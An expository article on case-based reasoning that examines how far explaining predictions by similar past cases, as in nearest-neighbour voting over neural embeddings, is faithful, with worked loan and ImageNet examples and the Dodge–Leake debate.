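# Explaining predictions by similar past cases: what case-based reasoning offers over opaque neural networks

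## What it means to explain a prediction by similar cases

Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer answers a new question by finding similar questions it already has answers to and reusing those answers. Each stored example, together with its known outcome, is a case, and the collection of cases a system consults is its case base, or memory. Research on the approach began in the early 1980s. Its supporters have long claimed that it has an advantage over neural networks because a system that decides by looking up past cases can show those cases as its reasons. The claim is partly right, but how far it holds depends on how the system uses its cases and what counts as similar.

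Suppose a bank uses a neural network to screen loan applications, and the network rejects one. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands or millions of numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs fit past results. The network turns the application into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the applicant in the rest of the calculation. The bank's engineers can inspect all these numbers and still find no reason for the refusal, which is what people mean when they call the network opaque. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the term black box for a model whose formula is too complicated for any human to understand, or whose owner keeps it secret.

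The bank can explain the refusal by showing the applicant similar cases, say five earlier borrowers with about the same income, debts and loan size, four of whom defaulted. These five are the applicant's nearest neighbours, the stored cases closest to the new application under some chosen measure of distance. The measure might compare embeddings or the entries on the form.

Feature attribution is another way to explain a prediction. It gives each part of the input a score for its share in the prediction. For example, existing debts might score minus seven and years in the same job plus three. For a picture or text, the scores usually appear as a heatmap laid over it.

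The engineers can also try probing. They record the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass on) for many applicants, and train a small separate classifier to recover some fact about each applicant from these activations, such as whether the applicant is over sixty. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry that information. Probing alone does not show whether the network used it in refusing the loan.

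Of the three, cases are the easiest to read. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote several kinds of explanation for fictional customers to study how just automated decisions seem to people. In one example, an insurer's computer had refused its cheapest premium to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. The case-based explanation described Claire, a previous customer aged 38 with nearly the same driving record, who had one accident in the following year. It also said that the decision rested on thousands of similar cases, but Sarah could not tell from it whether or how the computer had used Claire's case, or how many drivers just like her had no accident.

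### Reasoning from past cases

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe the method as solving a new problem by recalling a similar earlier one and reusing the knowledge gained from it. In one of their examples, a financial consultant facing a difficult credit decision remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. They divide the process into a cycle of four steps, of which finding a similar case is only the first: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

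A computer in the consultant's place would first decide which facts about the new company matter, then retrieve the stored case that best matches them. It would reuse the old recommendation, changing it if needed to allow for differences between the two companies. It would then revise the recommendation by testing it in the world or asking an expert, and repairing it if it fails. Last, it would retain the new problem and its confirmed answer as another case, or modify an old case, so that later searches can use what it learned. General knowledge of the subject may support all of these steps, though some systems rely on it heavily and others don't use it.

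Aamodt and Plaza expect a typical case to have some internal structure, which a labelled row of numbers lacks. They also expect the system to adapt old solutions to new circumstances. When the task is only classification, the system answers with the class of the most similar case and has nothing to adapt. A predictor that classifies a loan by a vote of its nearest neighbours is this simpler kind of system. It retrieves and reuses cases but leaves revision to people.

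Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, bases case-based reasoning on two assumptions, that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem a system meets tend to recur. Neither assumption holds in every domain, and where similar cases are a poor way to predict an outcome, they are also a poor way to explain the prediction. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, returns to the example of Claire and points out that accidents are partly a matter of chance. Two drivers with the same habits can have very different numbers of accidents in a year, so Sarah would have good reason to be sceptical. House prices are more regular, so a similar past sale is better evidence.

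Early models of explanation by similar cases came from law and medicine. Leake's 1996 chapter describes a tax lawyer who wants a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer finds earlier cases in which the taxpayer got the deduction and argues that they are closer to the client's situation than the cases in which the taxpayer did not. HYPO, a system from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, used precedents similarly, to produce and assess arguments for both sides of a dispute instead of a single answer. Phyllis Koton at MIT built CASEY, a heart-failure system that stored each patient's observed findings along with the causal explanation of the diagnosis. The legal model is still in use. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, belongs to a line of work that applies arguments from precedent to data-driven decisions, treating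 training examples as decided cases.

The comparison with law overstates how much a modern predictor's cases explain, though. A court's precedent usually comes with a written opinion, and a case in CASEY came with a causal explanation, but a past borrower in a bank's files is labelled only "repaid" or "defaulted", with no reason given.

### Three claims against neural networks

Watson, in *Case-Based Reasoning*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Auckland, bluntly states the advocates' position that a case-based system shows its reasons, lets people edit it, and learns without retraining.

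Watson argues that precedent is an accepted way to justify a decision, and that users easily understand a process that retrieves the best-matching past cases. In a neural network, by contrast, inputs "disappear into a black box" and come out the other side without justification, so users have to trust the computer. Leake had drawn the same contrast in 1996, writing that neural networks "cannot provide explanations of their decisions", while a case-based system can present actual prior cases to support its conclusions. The claim about neural networks is no longer true as stated, because feature attribution and probing both exist to explain them. The dispute is now about whether anyone should believe the results.

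The claim that case-based systems are transparent also needs qualifying. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, recommend explanation by cases but concede that case-based systems are "not wholly transparent". Much of a system's knowledge of its subject can be built into the similarity measure, so a novice who lacks that knowledge may not see why a retrieved case is relevant, even though an expert sees it at once.

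Unlike a trained network, a case-based system contains records of individual cases that people can edit. Watson lists editing and deleting cases as periodic maintenance, and Leake expected that a user might add a missing case without an expert's help. If a past borrower's record wrongly shows a default, a clerk can correct it, and the system will use the corrected record from then on.

A case-based system also learns case by case. Aamodt and Plaza stress that a newly solved problem is available for future problems as soon as the system has stored it. Watson notes in a slide that this requires no new rules and "no retraining of neural networks". Leake concludes that a builder can release a system with a small stock of "seed cases" and add more only where it fails.

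These two claims hold for the case base but not for the similarity measure. Watson's own maintenance step includes tuning the similarity measure and feature weights, and Leake warned that builders may have to rework how a system describes and indexes its cases as they come to understand the task better. If the measure compares embeddings from a neural network, that rework may well require retraining the network.

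### Cases that decide and cases that accompany

Watson, and Leake in 1996, both describe a system that consults its cases to reach an answer. In much explanation by cases, the system doesn't use the cases that way.

A nearest-neighbour predictor computes its prediction from similar past cases. For example, a lender's system finds the five past borrowers most similar to an applicant, counts four defaults and refuses the loan because of that count. If those five were deleted, the system would count the next five, who may well have repaid, and the decision could change.

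Suppose the bank's neural network refuses the loan, and a separate program then searches the training data for borrowers who resemble the applicant. Deleting those borrowers from the data would not change the trained network's decision. They did help shape the network during training, but so did all the other borrowers, and resemblance does not measure how much each one contributed. This kind of explanation is post hoc, meaning that it is produced after the decision and the model did not use it to decide. Nugent and Cunningham built a program that explains in this way for a network that estimates the alcohol level in a drinker's blood.

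An applicant who sees only the bank's letter cannot tell the two situations apart, because the letter could describe the same five borrowers in the same words in both.

Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, calls it a bad idea to explain a prediction by cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour predictor or something similar. Dodge's most telling evidence is the self-refuting explanation, as when a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and cites people in the training data with identical features, most of whom did not reoffend. In an earlier study, a model that Dodge and colleagues had trained on a real dataset produced such contradictions for 16% of the test data. A majority vote among the same people could not, because it would predict whatever most of them had done.

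In a 2022 reply to Dodge, Leake draws a milder conclusion from much the same distinction. For readers who want to know whether an answer is likely to be right, accurate cases from a regular domain are useful evidence however the program found them. Readers who want to know whether to trust the system need cases linked to its own reasoning. A designer can try to supply that link by making the search for cases weigh the same factors as the network. Leake is right that both needs are real, but a refused loan applicant is usually asking about the system. Cases of borrowers who defaulted are evidence that people in the applicant's position tend not to repay, but even if that is true, it may have had nothing to do with the refusal.

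### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that produced the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it leaves the judge confident in a false belief about how the model reached its prediction.

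Something similar has happened in practice with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found that race was important in an approximation to COMPAS and wrongly concluded that it was important in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues argue that people should build interpretable models, including case-based ones, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

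Jacovi and Goldberg are warier. They argue that calling a model interpretable by design is only a claim, which needs the same testing as any post hoc method. They cite attention, a component of many language networks that assigns weights to words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view. The same warning applies to networks that compare an input with learned prototypes. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of it. Degrees are useful for describing a nearest-neighbour vote, for example, because the list of neighbours faithfully shows which borrowers voted and how, but not why those borrowers counted as near.

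American credit law requires lenders to explain refusals faithfully. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the rules on refused credit, requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give the true reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. A bare list of similar borrowers names no factor, so it seems unlikely to satisfy this rule by itself, even when the decision was in fact based on those borrowers.

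### Four tests

An engineer can test whether an explanation shows what determined a prediction by deleting the cases it cites, or changing the features it scores highly, and checking whether the prediction changes. Asking people whether the explanation looks right can't replace this test because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

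An explanation is sufficient if every input that fits it receives the same prediction. For example, "income below £15,000 and debts above £10,000" is a sufficient explanation for a refusal if the bank's system refuses everyone who meets both conditions. A list of five similar borrowers doesn't provide such a condition, so the next applicant can't work out from it what to expect. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues) also argues that even the neighbours that determined a result can be impractical as an explanation when each has hundreds or thousands of features.

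Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them, and success in those experiments is no evidence that the explanation is faithful to how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the heatmap than without it, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides.

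**Does it give a usable means of correction?** In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The German-based site datenschutz-notizen quotes the judgment as entitling people to be told "the procedure and principles actually applied". An applicant who learns which past borrowers counted against the loan might object that one record is wrong, or that the resemblance is superficial. The bank can quickly correct a wrong record, but the second objection concerns the similarity measure, and deleting a case does not resolve it.

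## How stored cases vote on a prediction, and what the vote explains

Image classifiers can count the votes of similar cases as the bank's system did with five past borrowers, though they usually have many more stored cases and give them unequal votes. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. A neural network measures how alike two images are, and a database search finds the stored images most like the new one.

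The network, called the encoder, is trained before the system stores any cases and does not change afterwards. The main experiments used DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled photographs and released in 2023. The cases came from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with another 50,000 for testing.

The encoder turns each training photograph into an embedding, which the system stores in memory with the photograph's label. This takes one pass through the network per photograph and no training. Nakata, Ng and colleagues had earlier built a system that worked the same way, described in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*. They needed 5.3 gigabytes for the embeddings and labels of all the training photographs, and 152 gigabytes to store the photographs as well. The vote uses only the embeddings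 and labels, but people need the photographs because they can't interpret embeddings.

When a new photograph arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the system measures the cosine distance between this embedding and the stored ones. For a new embedding q and a stored embedding z, the distance is

D(q, z) = 1 − (q · z) / (‖q‖ ‖z‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The distance is therefore 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The system sorts the cases by distance, keeps the k nearest and adds up their votes for each label. Nakata and colleagues used a graphics processor to compare a new photograph with all 1.28 million cases in about a tenth of a millisecond.

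### How much each neighbour counts

Nakata and colleagues gave every neighbour one vote and got the best results with k at around 10. With equal votes, a larger k soon makes predictions worse. The hundredth neighbour is less similar to the new photograph than the first and more likely to belong to another class, but its vote counts just as much. If only a few stored cases match well, the other neighbours can outvote them.

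The usual remedy is to give closer cases more weight. Softmax weighting gives a neighbour with cosine similarity s (one minus its distance) a weight proportional to exp(s / 0.07), scaled so that the weights add up to one. *Growing to See* (2026), a paper on training image encoders, still uses this rule. It tries k at 10, 20, 100 and 200 and reports whichever gives the highest accuracy on the test photographs, which slightly inflates the result.

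Softmax weights don't solve the problem, because the distances to the nearest cases are often almost equal. Nakata and colleagues list the distances for one photograph of a tiger: 0.062, 0.068, 0.076, 0.080 and 0.080. The softmax formula gives the nearest case 23% of the vote and the fifth 18%, when an even split would give each 20%. With weights this even, many poor matches can still outvote the good ones, so accuracy falls as k grows.

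Geirhos and colleagues use the distances only to sort the cases, and then weight each case by its place in the order:

w = 1 / (2 + rank)

Each case's vote is weighted by 1/(rank + 2), so the nearest case gets 1/3, the second 1/4, the tenth 1/12 and the hundredth 1/102. In a vote among a hundred neighbours, the first ten hold 43% of the total weight, compared with 10% if all votes were equal. A large k therefore does much less harm than it would with equal votes. Geirhos and colleagues found that this rule was more accurate than the softmax weighting. Adding 2 to the rank keeps the nearest case from dominating, because it then counts only a third more than the second case instead of twice as much.

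The rule gives the first-place photograph a weight of 1/3 whether it is nearly identical or merely the least bad match in the memory. The vote looks equally strong in both situations, so a reader also needs to see the distances to know whether the system had any good precedent.

### A vote among five cases

Suppose k is five and the neighbours' labels, from nearest to farthest, are A, B, B, C and A. Deleting the nearest case moves the other four up one place, and the sixth-nearest case, with label C, becomes the fifth. The table shows the vote before and after the deletion.

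| Rank | Weight | Label | Label after deleting the nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | A | B |
| 2 | 0.250 | B | B |
| 3 | 0.200 | B | C |
| 4 | 0.167 | C | A |
| 5 | 0.143 | A | C |

In the original vote, A gets 0.333 + 0.143 = 0.476, B gets 0.450 and C gets 0.167, so the system predicts A. If each case had one vote, A and B would tie. After the deletion, B gets 0.583, C gets 0.343 and A gets 0.167, so the system predicts B.

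A reader can repeat this by hand for the other four cases. Deleting the fifth, which is the other A, also makes B win, by 0.450 to 0.333. Deleting the C or either B leaves A ahead. The prediction therefore depended on both A cases, including the one with the smallest weight, but not on any single one of the others.

### What the list accounts for

Once the embeddings are fixed, the prediction depends only on the labels of the five nearest cases and their order, so an engineer can calculate exactly how removing a case would change it. To find out what an ordinary network would have predicted without one of its training photographs, the engineer would have to retrain the network or estimate the answer.

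A list of five cases is slightly too short for checking a prediction, because the result of deleting one depends on which case joins the bottom of the list. A system designed to let people check its predictions should also show the next case or two. Even then, the list would not be a sufficient explanation, just as the list of borrowers was not.

As with the borrowers, the bigger limitation is that the vote does not explain why these cases were nearest. Nakata and colleagues ran the same kind of vote over the same ImageNet photographs with two encoders of the same architecture. The vote was right 74.0% of the time with CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and 26.7% of the time with an encoder trained to fill in the masked parts of photographs. A user could see the cases and the arithmetic equally well in both systems.

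The encoder may also have learned from the photographs that later serve as cases. In *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*, Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026) train their encoders at Meta partly on ImageNet photographs, without using the labels. Deleting one of those photographs from a case base would remove its vote exactly, but not whatever the encoder had learned from it.

### The price in accuracy

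The natural alternative to the vote is a linear readout on the same embeddings. For each class, training finds a weight for every number in the embedding. The readout multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts the class with the highest total. It doesn't use stored cases when it runs, so it has none to offer as an explanation.

Geirhos and colleagues report 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet for nearest neighbours and 86.3% for a linear readout. On 50,000 test photographs, nearest neighbours would make about 1,400 more mistakes. On ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong, accuracy was 58.8% for nearest neighbours and 71.3% for the readout. The gap is probably wider there because unusual photographs have few close matches in the memory. The readout has also learned which numbers in the embedding separate the classes, while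 cosine distance uses no learned weights.

Newer encoders have raised both scores. *Perception Encoder* (2025), also from Meta, reports results for its largest encoder, PEcore-G, and for the largest version of DINOv2. In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested PEcore-G again, along with a version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They used a plain majority vote among ten neighbours and did not report a linear readout.

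| Encoder | Reported by | Neighbours | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | Geirhos and colleagues | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2, largest | *Perception Encoder* | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| PEcore-G | *Perception Encoder* | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| PEcore-G | Zhu and colleagues | 87.2% | not reported |
| DINOv3-H+ | Zhu and colleagues | 85.4% | not reported |

The best vote in the table now beats the linear readout that Geirhos and colleagues used for comparison, but when a single paper reports both methods, the readout still leads by nearly three points. Better embeddings help both methods, so they have not eliminated this gap. They do let a smaller network reach a given accuracy. One of Zhu and colleagues' own encoders, with 86 million adjustable numbers, reaches 84.1% by neighbour voting, slightly more than the version of DINOv2 in the visual memory, which has about 300 million.

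Some published comparisons also give the readout more information than the vote. In *Growing to See*, the vote uses one summary embedding of the whole photograph, while the readout uses that embedding plus the average of the embeddings of the photograph's small patches. This extra information may account for part of the measured gap between the two.

Another part comes from ImageNet's labels, which are often wrong or incomplete. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel the test photographs in 625 of the 1,000 classes, allowing several labels where a photograph showed several things. The annotators did not accept the original label for about 14% of the photographs. The team then tested a range of systems on both sets of labels. The accuracy of a vote among 11 neighbours, using the largest DINOv3 encoder, rose from 84.2%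 on the old labels to 85.6% on the new ones, while the best conventionally trained classifier stayed at about 90%. Correcting the labels therefore closed roughly a quarter of the gap between these two systems, which differ in their encoders as well as in how they decide.

The vote gained little from the better labels because its cases still had the old ones. Kisel and colleagues separately examined 1,894 photographs whose single correct label differed from the original. The vote got 27% of these right, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that classified the photographs without any neighbours, got 38%. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels did about as badly as the vote, so the weakness is not limited to case-based systems. In a case-based system, however, a person can open the list of cases and see which labels led to the errors.

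### Reading the mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues used the lists in this way on ImageNet-A. The neighbours of photographs the system got wrong tended to be sensible matches, and in some cases the official label was in doubt rather than the prediction. An accuracy score counts such a photograph as an error, but the list of neighbours lets a person distinguish a poor match from a good match with a disputed label.

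Nakata and colleagues give an example of an error caused by mislabelled cases. Their system classified a photograph of a partridge as a ruffed grouse, a similar-looking bird. The nearest stored photograph, at a distance of 0.000, was practically the same picture, but it was labelled "ruffed grouse". Four more of the ten neighbours had the same label, and a later audit of ImageNet had rejected the labels of all five. The other five neighbours were correctly labelled partridges, so the vote was tied, and the system chose "ruffed grouse". After the researchers removed the photographs with rejected labels from the case base, the system answered "partridge".

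Rank weighting would have made this mistake worse, because it gives the nearest cases the most weight and so amplifies errors in their labels. The five mislabeled cases ranked first, second, fourth, ninth and tenth, which would have given ruffed grouse 0.924 against 0.679 for partridge.

A sensible-looking list of neighbours doesn't prove that the official label is mistaken. The encoder is meant to put lookalikes together, so the neighbours will often look reasonable even when the prediction is wrong, as grouse would beside a partridge. Someone who knows the birds still has to decide. There are also other ways to find doubtful labels. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to re-examine photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the team's own new labels, and showed them several anonymous suggestions. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's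 answer or added it to theirs. Neighbours have the advantage of locating the fault, because they show which stored records produced the answer.

### When another model reads the neighbours

Geirhos and colleagues also tried replacing the vote with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that takes both images and text. They gave it the neighbours to use in classifying the new photograph. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 88.5%, above both the vote and the linear readout. Without the neighbours, Gemini's accuracy was 69.6%.

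The labelled neighbours clearly helped Gemini, and they may have done so partly by showing which names ImageNet uses for objects, as well as what the objects look like. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4% when they corrected the labels, which suggests that general-purpose models lose points partly because they don't follow ImageNet's labelling conventions.

The change makes the prediction harder to explain, even though the list on the screen looks the same. Arithmetic no longer links the cases to the prediction. Gemini's answer may depend on the nearest case, a distant one, or only what it learned in training. An engineer can still delete a neighbour to test its effect, but must run Gemini again for each deletion because nobody can work out the result from the list. The jump from 69.6% to 88.5% shows that neighbours matter on average, but not which neighbour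 mattered for a particular photograph, or whether any did.

An engineer could ask Gemini for its reasons, but would have to test the answer like any other explanation of an opaque model. The cases are now evidence in the model's input, and their vote no longer determines the prediction.

The same loss can occur without a language model. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) describes an image classifier that, like the visual memory, finds the nearest stored items by cosine similarity. It then blends them with the new image through cross-attention, a network component that learns how much of each item to mix in. Further steps compare the blend with a representation of each class and combine the results for images and text. Cross-attention gives each neighbour a weight, but printing these weights beside the pictures as votes would be misleading, because they apply to embeddings that the network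 processes further, not to labels that anyone can count. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against treating attention as a built-in explanation applies here too.

A designer who wants the extra accuracy should therefore check how much of it a better encoder would supply. Zhu and colleagues got 87.2% from a plain vote among ten neighbours, only 1.3 points below the result with Gemini, and a reader can check the vote count behind each of those predictions. Gemini would probably also do better with the newer encoder's neighbours, so keeping the plain vote is still likely to mean somewhat lower accuracy.

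## Why two cases count as similar

A case-based system can use a distance measure to pick the past cases nearest to a new one, then predict by a vote among them. A reader can check the vote by hand, but the list of neighbours doesn't show why those cases counted as close. This is the main objection in principle to calling such systems transparent. If a neural network computes the distance, that calculation is the opaque part of the system, and showing the cases doesn't explain it.

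### One applicant and two earlier ones

The difficulty exists even when people set the distance themselves. Suppose the bank describes each applicant by income and debt, in thousands of pounds. A new applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The case base holds two earlier applicants: A, with an income of 42 and a debt of 20, whom the bank approved, and B, with an income of 50 and a debt of 11, whom it refused. The system copies the outcome of the nearest case, using the squared distance

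D = w₁ × (difference in income)² + w₂ × (difference in debt)²

where w₁ and w₂ are weights that someone at the bank has chosen.

| Case | Income part | Debt part | Distance with equal weights | Distance with income weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (approved) | 4 | 100 | 104 | 108 |
| B (refused) | 100 | 1 | 101 | 201 |

With both weights at 1, B is nearest and the system refuses the loan, but once the income weight passes 1.03, A is nearest and the system approves it. The bank might make such a change by accident if it recorded incomes in hundreds of pounds and left debts in thousands, because income differences would then count a hundred times as much.

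If the bank showed the applicant this table, the applicant would see that B was nearest because the two debts almost matched, and could argue that an income gap of £10,000 ought to count for more. Someone who receives only B's file can't make that argument, because the file doesn't show the weights.

With embeddings, a program could still show how much each number contributes to the distance, but nobody would know what the numbers stand for. Networks are also increasingly used to determine distances for tabular data, where people could have set them by hand. In *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*, Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025) train a network for such data to act as a nearest-neighbour classifier, and report no loss of performance. People can then see how past cases are used in a prediction, but the network still determines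 how close those cases are to the new one.

### Encoders disagree about similarity

Geirhos and colleagues compared what two encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, treat as similar. They hand-picked photographs from outside ImageNet that each contained several objects, then used each encoder to retrieve the nearest cases from the same ImageNet memory. DINOv2 mostly returned pictures of one object from the photograph, while CLIP often returned pictures that blended several of them.

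They then subtracted the nearest case's embedding from the photograph's embedding and searched again with what was left. With DINOv2, this second search mostly found pictures of a single different object that was also in the photograph, so its embeddings seem to represent the objects somewhat separately.

For a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, DINOv2 might list five dogs, and CLIP five scenes with a dog and a bicycle. Either list would look reasonable to a user who saw only that list. A few hand-picked photographs can't show how common the difference is. But when twenty neighbours from the same memory voted on each prediction, the system was right 83.6% of the time with DINOv2 and 79.6% with CLIP, so the two versions must have given different answers for at least about 2,000 of the 50,000 test photographs.

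### Dodge's objections and Leake's replies

Distance is one of Dodge's four reasons for rejecting explanation by cases. This objection also applies to nearest-neighbour predictors. Dodge grants that cases accurately show how such a predictor reached its prediction, but adds that the other criticisms may still apply.

The same distance between cases can matter more for one applicant than for another. An applicant with enormous debts may be so far from approval that every case within ten units is a refusal. For an applicant close to the line between approval and refusal, a case ten units away can have the opposite outcome.

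Missing information can also change which past case is nearest. Suppose A had been in the same job for 3 years, B for 15 and the new applicant for 2. If the bank added this figure to the distance with a weight of 1, A would be at 105 and B at 270, and the refusal would become an approval. Dodge contrasts such decisions with chess, where the position on the board captures the whole situation and nearby positions are related. Records about people always leave something out. An insurer that compares driving histories, for example, may not know how much the drivers drink.

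Leake accepts that both problems are real, but replies that researchers have found workable features in many domains and that "similarity may itself be explained". This reply works well for the two earlier applicants, since the table above is such an explanation. It helps less with the missing job history, because an explanation of the distance can't include a fact that the bank never recorded. Missing facts probably weaken other kinds of explanation too, as Dodge concedes. For embeddings, someone still has to do the work that Leake describes.

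Dodge also considers cases too weak as evidence for the claims people base on them. In a well-known story, someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he answers, "That's where the money is." This is a fact about banks, whereas "I wanted the money" would have explained his decision. Neither answer would have justified it. Dodge thinks a list of similar cases is like Sutton's answer because it describes only the circumstances of a decision. Such a list also isn't proof, since a few agreeing examples can't establish a general rule.

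Leake agrees about proof but thinks cases can do more than reassure people about an outcome. Readers can use them to judge the quality of the answer if they know the subject or if the system explains why it retrieved those cases.

Leake also sorts explanations by two properties: whether the search for cases is tied to the system's own reasoning, and whether the system explains why the cases are relevant. A vote over embeddings has only the first property. Leake considers that enough to establish trust in a system, which seems too generous. B's record determined the refusal exactly, but an applicant who saw it would not know that a 4% increase in one weight would reverse the decision.

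Dodge also worries about access to the data. A system can explain by cases only if its operator still has them and may show them to the person asking. Dodge imagines a robot that botches a delivery to a customer called Alice, and asks whether Alice should be able to see information about other people's deliveries. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination of birth date, gender and location can identify someone. Leake mostly concedes the point, writing that privacy has had little attention from researchers, but adds that other kinds of explanation have drawbacks too, such as giving away a company's trade secrets. Explaining similarity makes the privacy problem worse, since the bank can't show why B resembles the applicant without disclosing B's income and debt.

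Dodge's remaining objection is that people seem to dislike these explanations. The evidence includes the study by Binns and colleagues that introduced Claire. Leake notes that participants in that study disliked these explanations mainly when they could compare several kinds. Some participants also thought the system had too few examples, so Leake recommends explaining how well the case base covers the problem.

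### Learning weights that people can read

Leake has since helped build a system meant to explain why it counts two cases as similar. In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) describe an improved version of NN-kNN, a neural network they first presented in 2024. Its layers carry out the steps of a nearest-neighbour prediction, so training can adjust how distance is measured while the prediction is still based on past cases.

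The network measures the difference between the new input and a stored case on each feature separately, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results to get a distance D. Each case also has a radius r, which limits how far its influence reaches. The case's activation, meaning how strongly it responds to the input, is

activation = σ(8(r − D)/B − 4)

where B is the radius that every case has before training, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a case whose radius is still B, the activation is 0.98 if the input is identical to the case, 0.5 at half the radius and 0.02 at the edge. The network multiplies each activation by a learned weight for that case, adds up the results for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

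An input far from every stored case therefore activates almost nothing, so a reader can see that the system had no good precedent. A reader can't tell this from the rank weights in the visual memory.

Training also sets the feature weights. In the 2024 version, either all cases shared one set of weights or every case had its own. The newer version learns a few shared sets, and each case mixes them in its own proportions. The network keeps the weights from going much below zero, so a larger difference on a feature makes two cases less similar, as a reader would expect.

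The clearest success is on a small artificial dataset of 220 points in stripes of alternating class. Each point has two features, x and y, and its class depends only on x where x is below 100 and only on y elsewhere. Ye and colleagues report an accuracy of 93% for NN-kNN with four shared sets of weights, compared with 67% for an ordinary neural network. When they allowed two or more sets, the network learned one set that ignored x and another that ignored y. Anyone who looked at those weights could work out much of the rule behind the data. The 2024 version reached 97%, but a reader would have to inspect separate weights for every case.

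On photographs, NN-kNN stays accurate, but its feature weights can no longer be interpreted. Ye and colleagues put a small image network in front of NN-kNN and trained the two together on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The combination was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the ordinary version of the same image network. But the feature weights now applied to 128 numbers from the image network, and nobody can name what those numbers measure. Extra sets of weights made no significant difference.

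To save computation, the system also compared each photograph with a sample of only 500 of the 50,000 stored ones. The most similar case may not have been in the sample, so even the list of cases should be read with some caution.

In a test on film reviews, the most active case for the sentence "I loved looking at this movie" was "I loved this film", where the similarity is obvious. The next most active was a joke about not rushing to the theatre, taken from a negative review. Its activation of 0.17 measures how much it counted, but a reader can only guess why it counted. Ye and colleagues have not yet formally tested how interpretable the system is.

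### Marking the parts that match

When cases are photographs, a system can mark the regions that make two of them similar. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) developed two ways to do this for a network that does not use cases to make its predictions.

Their faster method works on convolutional networks, which process an image as a grid of regions and represent each region by a list of numbers. The method scores how important each region of the new image is to the prediction and picks the region with the highest score. It then retrieves the 50 nearest training images and searches all their regions for the one whose numbers are most similar to those of the chosen region. To avoid matching irrelevant background, it considers only regions that score more than a fifth of the highest score in their own image. It then draws a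 box around each of the two matching regions. The other method cuts the images into irregular patches and also works for networks without such a grid, but it takes about a minute per image instead of two seconds.

In one example, a network classified a zebra as a fence. The marked patches covered blue background and grass, which suggests that the network had learned to associate such scenery with fences. A reader shown only the two whole photographs would probably have guessed that the stripes caused the error.

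Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on the marked regions. They covered the regions in the training images, trained the network further on the damaged images and measured its accuracy on new images. With the patch method, accuracy on a set of bird photographs was 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random regions instead. On ImageNet the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%. The marked regions were therefore much more important than random ones for telling birds apart, but only slightly more important on ImageNet, where the rest of the photograph is often enough to identify the class.

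These tests support the choice of regions in general, but not the stronger claim that a box in a training image shows where the network learned a feature. The search finds the best match among 50 neighbours, and the network may have learned the feature from thousands of other images. The boxes also don't show what makes two regions match. Two boxes around spotted fur could match because of the colour, the texture or the size of the spots.

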